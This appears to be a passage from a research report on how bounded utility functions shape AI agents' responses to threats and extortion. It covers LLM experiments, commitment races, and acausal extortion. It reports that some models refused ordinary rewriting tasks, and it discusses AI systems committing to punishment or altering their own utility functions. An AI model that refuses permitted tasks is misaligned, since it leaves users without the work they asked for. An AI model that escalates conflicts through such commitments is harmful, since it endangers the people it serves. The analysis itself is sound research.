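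Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models to maximise expected utility, ignore pointless threats and give in to sufficiently severe and credible ones, so we can learn little from the results about how easy the models are to extort without such instructions.

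The simplest method was a prompt describing the surrogate goal. Another was to fine-tune GPT-3.5, training it further on 69 of the scenarios and testing it on the other 32. In a third method, the model checked whether somebody was threatening to burn their own money, rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten version. A fourth used the same steps but fine-tuned the model for the rewriting.

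Fine-tuning produced the closest match, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, which the researchers tested for partly with 1,216 situations in which the model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The models' behaviour changed by at most 1 to 5 per cent with the three-step method, depending on the model, and by about 9 per cent with fine-tuning. With the simple prompt, it changed by a little over 5 per cent if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 per cent if it didn't.

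The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, mostly because the model more often refused to answer, but it did not affect GPT-4's scores. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, which left only 55 of the 101 scenarios usable for the three-step method. All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, and newer ones might need less help. The experiments tested only the victim's side, not whether a threatener would choose to burn money. The researchers suggest that future work could measure how much other agents manage to extract.

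A designer could presumably use the same three steps to create a floor that applies only to threats. The second step would rewrite a threat to destroy $1 million of cargo as a threat to destroy $100,000 of it. The agent would keep its linear utility for everything else, so it would still buy insurance against storms and, if the hacker carried out his threat, still hire the salvage crew. For this to work, the agent would have to tell threats apart from other dangers and from ordinary trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult. If it mistook a storm warning for a threat, it would turn down the insurance.

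## Does a bound matter to an agent that refuses threats as a policy?

So far in this report, every agent has compared giving in with refusing only after receiving a threat, when its choice can no longer prevent that threat. But if threateners can predict how an agent will respond, its policy affects how many threats it receives. The agent may then do better by refusing threats that it would give in to if it judged each one separately.

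Suppose the shipping company will face at most one threat this year, and hackers know which companies pay. A company that pays has a 60 per cent chance of receiving a demand for $10,000, backed by a threat to destroy $1 million of cargo. A company that refuses has a 10 per cent chance of receiving the same demand, and the hackers carry out 30 per cent of their threats against companies that refuse. A company that refuses therefore has a 3 per cent chance of losing the cargo.

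With linear utility, the agent loses 0.6 × 10 = 6 units on average under a policy of paying and 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 under a policy of refusing, so it should pay. With utility truncated at −100, it loses only 0.03 × 100 = 3 on average by refusing, so it should refuse.

In general, paying costs *C* each time somebody makes a threat, and refusing costs *H* each time somebody makes a threat and carries it out. Refusing is the better policy when

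*C*/*H* > (rate of executed threats against refusers) / (rate of threats against payers).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.03/0.6, or 5 per cent. If hackers threatened payers and refusers equally often, it would be 30 per cent, the credibility of a single threat, and we would be back at the payment rule. (Paying attracts further threats, but the rate already includes them, so we should not count them again in *C*.)

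| Agent's utility | *C*/*H* | If it judges each threat separately | If it chooses a policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *v* | 1% | pays | pays |
| *v*/1,000 (rescaled) | 1% | pays | pays |
| *v* truncated at −100 | 10% | pays | refuses |
| tanh(*v*/100) | about 10% | pays | refuses |
| tanh(*v*/10,000) | about 1% | pays | pays |

Rescaling makes no difference here either, because it changes neither *C*/*H* nor the number of threats. The floor and the policy each reduce the hackers' leverage. If the size of the demand doesn't affect the chances, an agent with linear utility that judges each threat separately will pay up to $300,000. The floor alone lowers this to $30,000, the policy comparison alone to $50,000, and the two together to $5,000.

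The floor helps by limiting how much utility the agent can expect to lose by refusing. With a 3 per cent chance of an attack, the truncated agent's expected loss is at most 3 units, whatever the hackers threaten. Without a floor, a threat to destroy $50 million of property would raise it to 1,500 units. But the floor doesn't limit how much money the owners lose. If the hackers still destroy $1 million of cargo when they attack, refusing costs the owners $30,000 on average, five times as much as paying. The owners benefit only if the hackers limit the damage to about $100,000.

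### Refusing without a floor

If refusing prevented every threat, the right-hand side of the condition would be zero, so refusing would be the better policy however large *H* was, and a floor would add nothing. Yudkowsky makes an argument of this kind in a passage quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025). In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky adds a third option, Nuke, which gives both players −100. One player could demand to defect while the other cooperates, and threaten to choose Nuke otherwise. Nobody would have a reason to threaten a rock this way, because a rock always does the same thing. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade, but not from being able to respond to threats.

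A policy of refusing threats, like a floor that applies only to threats, leaves the agent free to insure against storms but requires it to recognise which demands are threats. In a discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a commenter warned against ignoring "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". The lender would repossess for its own benefit, so a reputation for ignoring such warnings would not stop it.

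Designers could also make an agent refuse threats by changing what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* suggests that an AI system could publicly change its utility function so that giving in to blackmail would lose it a lot of utility. If potential blackmailers believed that it would never give in, they would probably leave it alone. Such a change raises *C* instead of lowering *H*. If the owners made their linear agent count giving in as an extra loss of $300,000, its critical risk would be 31 per cent, and it would refuse the hackers even when judging each threat separately.

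Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* similarly suggests that a person with a strong sense of pride might prefer exposure to paying a blackmailer, and that blackmailers who knew this would have little reason to approach him.

### Threateners who make mistakes

Schwarz imagines a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. But Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

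A designer choosing a policy in advance can set that dispute aside and use the condition above. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, and a blackmailer threatens to ruin anyone who doesn't hand over $1. He threatens everyone who would pay and, by mistake, one in 1,000 of those who would refuse, and he always carries out the threat after a refusal. Payers then lose $1 each, while refusers lose $1,000 on average. Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million refusers.

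A floor changes this calculation. If the agent regards nothing as worse than losing $500, a policy of refusing costs it 50 cents on average, so it should refuse. But it would then also regard ruin as no worse than losing $500, which its designers may not want.

### Threateners who commit first

A threatener may also decide to ignore the victim's policy. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann considers two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and make no threat. But it might just as plausibly make a verifiable commitment to carry out the threat, and the victim would foresee this and give in. Baumann sees no obvious solution, and it is unclear whether better prediction on both sides favours the threatener or the victim. If only one side can predict the other, the side that can't may even have the advantage,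 because its opponent will see its commitments and adapt to them.

*The Commitment Races problem* compares this situation to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must swerve or crash. If both do this before seeing the other do it, they crash. Similarly, two AI systems might each commit to punishing anybody who bullies them, but disagree about which demands count as bullying. They could then end up in a war neither wanted.

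DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that a firm policy doesn't guarantee that the other side will adapt to it. The victim refuses to let the threatener's policy influence its own because it doesn't want to be exploited, and the threatener can reason the same way. "Updateless" agents follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything that weakens their bargaining position. Two such agents still face a game of Chicken if each ignores the other's commitments to protect that position, though some writers hope that updatelessness would avoid the problem. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* also predicts more coordination failures between such agents.

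These arguments show that clashes are possible, but not that they would be common. DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* questions whether agents would be under such pressure to commit quickly.

A floor limits how much utility an agent can lose in a clash, but it can also make the agent more willing to risk one, just as it made the agent decline insurance against storms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the hacker has already committed himself to destroying the $1 million of cargo if the agent refuses to pay, and that otherwise he will back down. The agent with linear utility pays the $10,000, while the truncated agent commits to refusing, which leaves the owners $40,000 worse off on average than paying would. If the threatener were an AI system with its own floor, it too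 might be more willing to commit itself to carrying out its threat, which would make a clash more likely.

### Giving in some of the time

Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* proposes a compromise, taken partly from a story by Yudkowsky. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A player who considers $5 fair but is offered $4 should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets $6 with that probability, which averages slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer.

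The same method works in Chicken. In Samin's example, a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other swerves, a crash gives both −100, and a fair agreement would give each 2. If the other driver swerves 97 per cent of the time, refusing to swerve yields an average of 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, so the threatener would do better with the fair agreement. The victim crashes only 3 per cent of the time, instead of every time as it would if it never swerved.

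We can apply this to the hacker, who demands $10,000 and would have to spend $50,000 to destroy $1 million of cargo. If he always carries out his threat after a refusal, the company can pay up to five-sixths of the time without making the threat profitable. If it pays 83 per cent of the time, the hacker loses an average of $200 per threat. The company loses an average of $178,300 per threat, compared with $1 million if it always refuses.

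If the hacker instead threatens $100,000 of cargo, which would cost him only $5,000 to destroy, the agent must pay less than a third of the time to keep the threat unprofitable. At 33 per cent, the company loses $70,300 per threat on average. These percentages depend on the hacker's gains and costs, so neither rescaling nor bounding the agent's utility changes them directly, and a floor matters only if it leads the hacker to choose the smaller threat.

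The agent has to know what the hacker stands to gain and lose. If it knows nothing about this, Samin recommends simply refusing. A commenter repeated DiGiovanni's objection that threateners have the same reason as victims to adopt strategies that don't depend on the other side. Against a hacker who threatens anyway, the agent still loses its cargo 17 per cent of the time.

### Punishing a refuser to frighten others

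Armstrong argues in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* that a threatener with many targets may want to punish a known refuser. If one of twenty targets resists, carrying out the threat shows the other nineteen what will happen if they resist too. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* makes the same reply to Yudkowsky's argument about the rock. Somebody might occasionally nuke a rock to convince other victims that becoming a rock won't protect them.

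Suppose our hacker demands $10,000 from each of twenty companies and one refuses. Destroying its cargo costs him $50,000, so the attack is worthwhile if it gets more than five of the other nineteen to pay when they would otherwise have refused.

A floor on the refusing agent's utility may do nothing to limit this attack. The hacker wants to impress the other companies, and if their agents have linear utility, destroying $1 million of cargo will frighten them more than destroying $100,000. If all twenty agents have a floor at −100, he doesn't need to show that he will destroy more than $100,000.

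Armstrong expects the opposite when there is one target and many potential extorters. The target has a strong reason to resist, because giving in would encourage the others, and no extorter has a reputation to protect with other targets. This may help explain why governments refuse to negotiate with terrorists. With many extorters and many targets, both sides have reputations to protect, and Armstrong finds the outcome hard to predict.

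The policies of other potential victims therefore matter too. If the other nineteen companies would refuse whatever happened to the first, the hacker would have no payments to protect and no reason to spend the $50,000. Baumann similarly concludes that threats are pointless in a population whose members never give in and quickly punish extortionists. But each member can try to leave deterring extortionists to the others.

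### Bounds within worlds and across worlds

In acausal extortion, the threatener sends no message. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of why a future AI system could not extort people this way. Once the victim has decided, carrying out the threat uses resources without changing the decision, so the system would do better if the victim believed the threat and it never had to follow through. The threat could work only if the two knew each other in detail, and Yudkowsky thinks no human has that knowledge. A commenter worried that this reassurance might not apply to AI systems dealing with each other.

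If some acausal threats do work, it matters where the floor applies. These papers don't discuss this question, so what follows is derived from the definition of expected utility.

An ordinary bounded utility function limits how bad any one possible world can be. The expected loss from refusing is the probability of each world in which a threatener acts, multiplied by a loss of at most *D*, and added up over those worlds. Suppose *D* is 1,000,000 and giving in costs 10. A single possible threatener with a probability of one in 10 million is far too unlikely to succeed. But suppose there are 1,000 such threateners, each in a different possible world, and one act by the agent would satisfy them all. Their combined probability is one in 10,000, so refusing has an expected loss of 100 and the agent gives in. (Other possible threateners might demand the opposite, which would offset this.)

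The floor still limits the total expected loss to *D*, however many threateners the agent imagines, because the probabilities of alternative worlds cannot add up to more than 1.

Now suppose the agent believes that all the worlds exist and cares about their total value. Its designers could put a floor under the value of each world or under the total. Suppose there are 100 worlds, each counting for 1 per cent of the total, and each has a threatener who can cause a loss of 1,000 units there. The table shows how much utility the agent loses if it refuses and all the threateners carry out their threats.

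| Number of threateners | Floor at −100 within each world | Floor at −50 on the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 |

Every additional threatener adds the same loss when the floor applies within each world. A floor on the total is reached after the first five threateners, so the rest add no further loss. It therefore protects the agent less than a floor within each world against a few threateners, but more against a large number.

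Squashing a total across merely possible worlds would not give designers the same protection. The probability-weighted total of those worlds' utilities is the agent's expected utility, and applying an increasing function to it doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. Truncating the total would only make the agent indifferent between options below the cut-off.

That indifference is also the drawback of putting a floor on total utility when all the worlds exist. If the agent becomes convinced that disasters elsewhere have already taken the total far below the floor, threats against its own world no longer influence it, but it also has no reason to protect anyone in that world.
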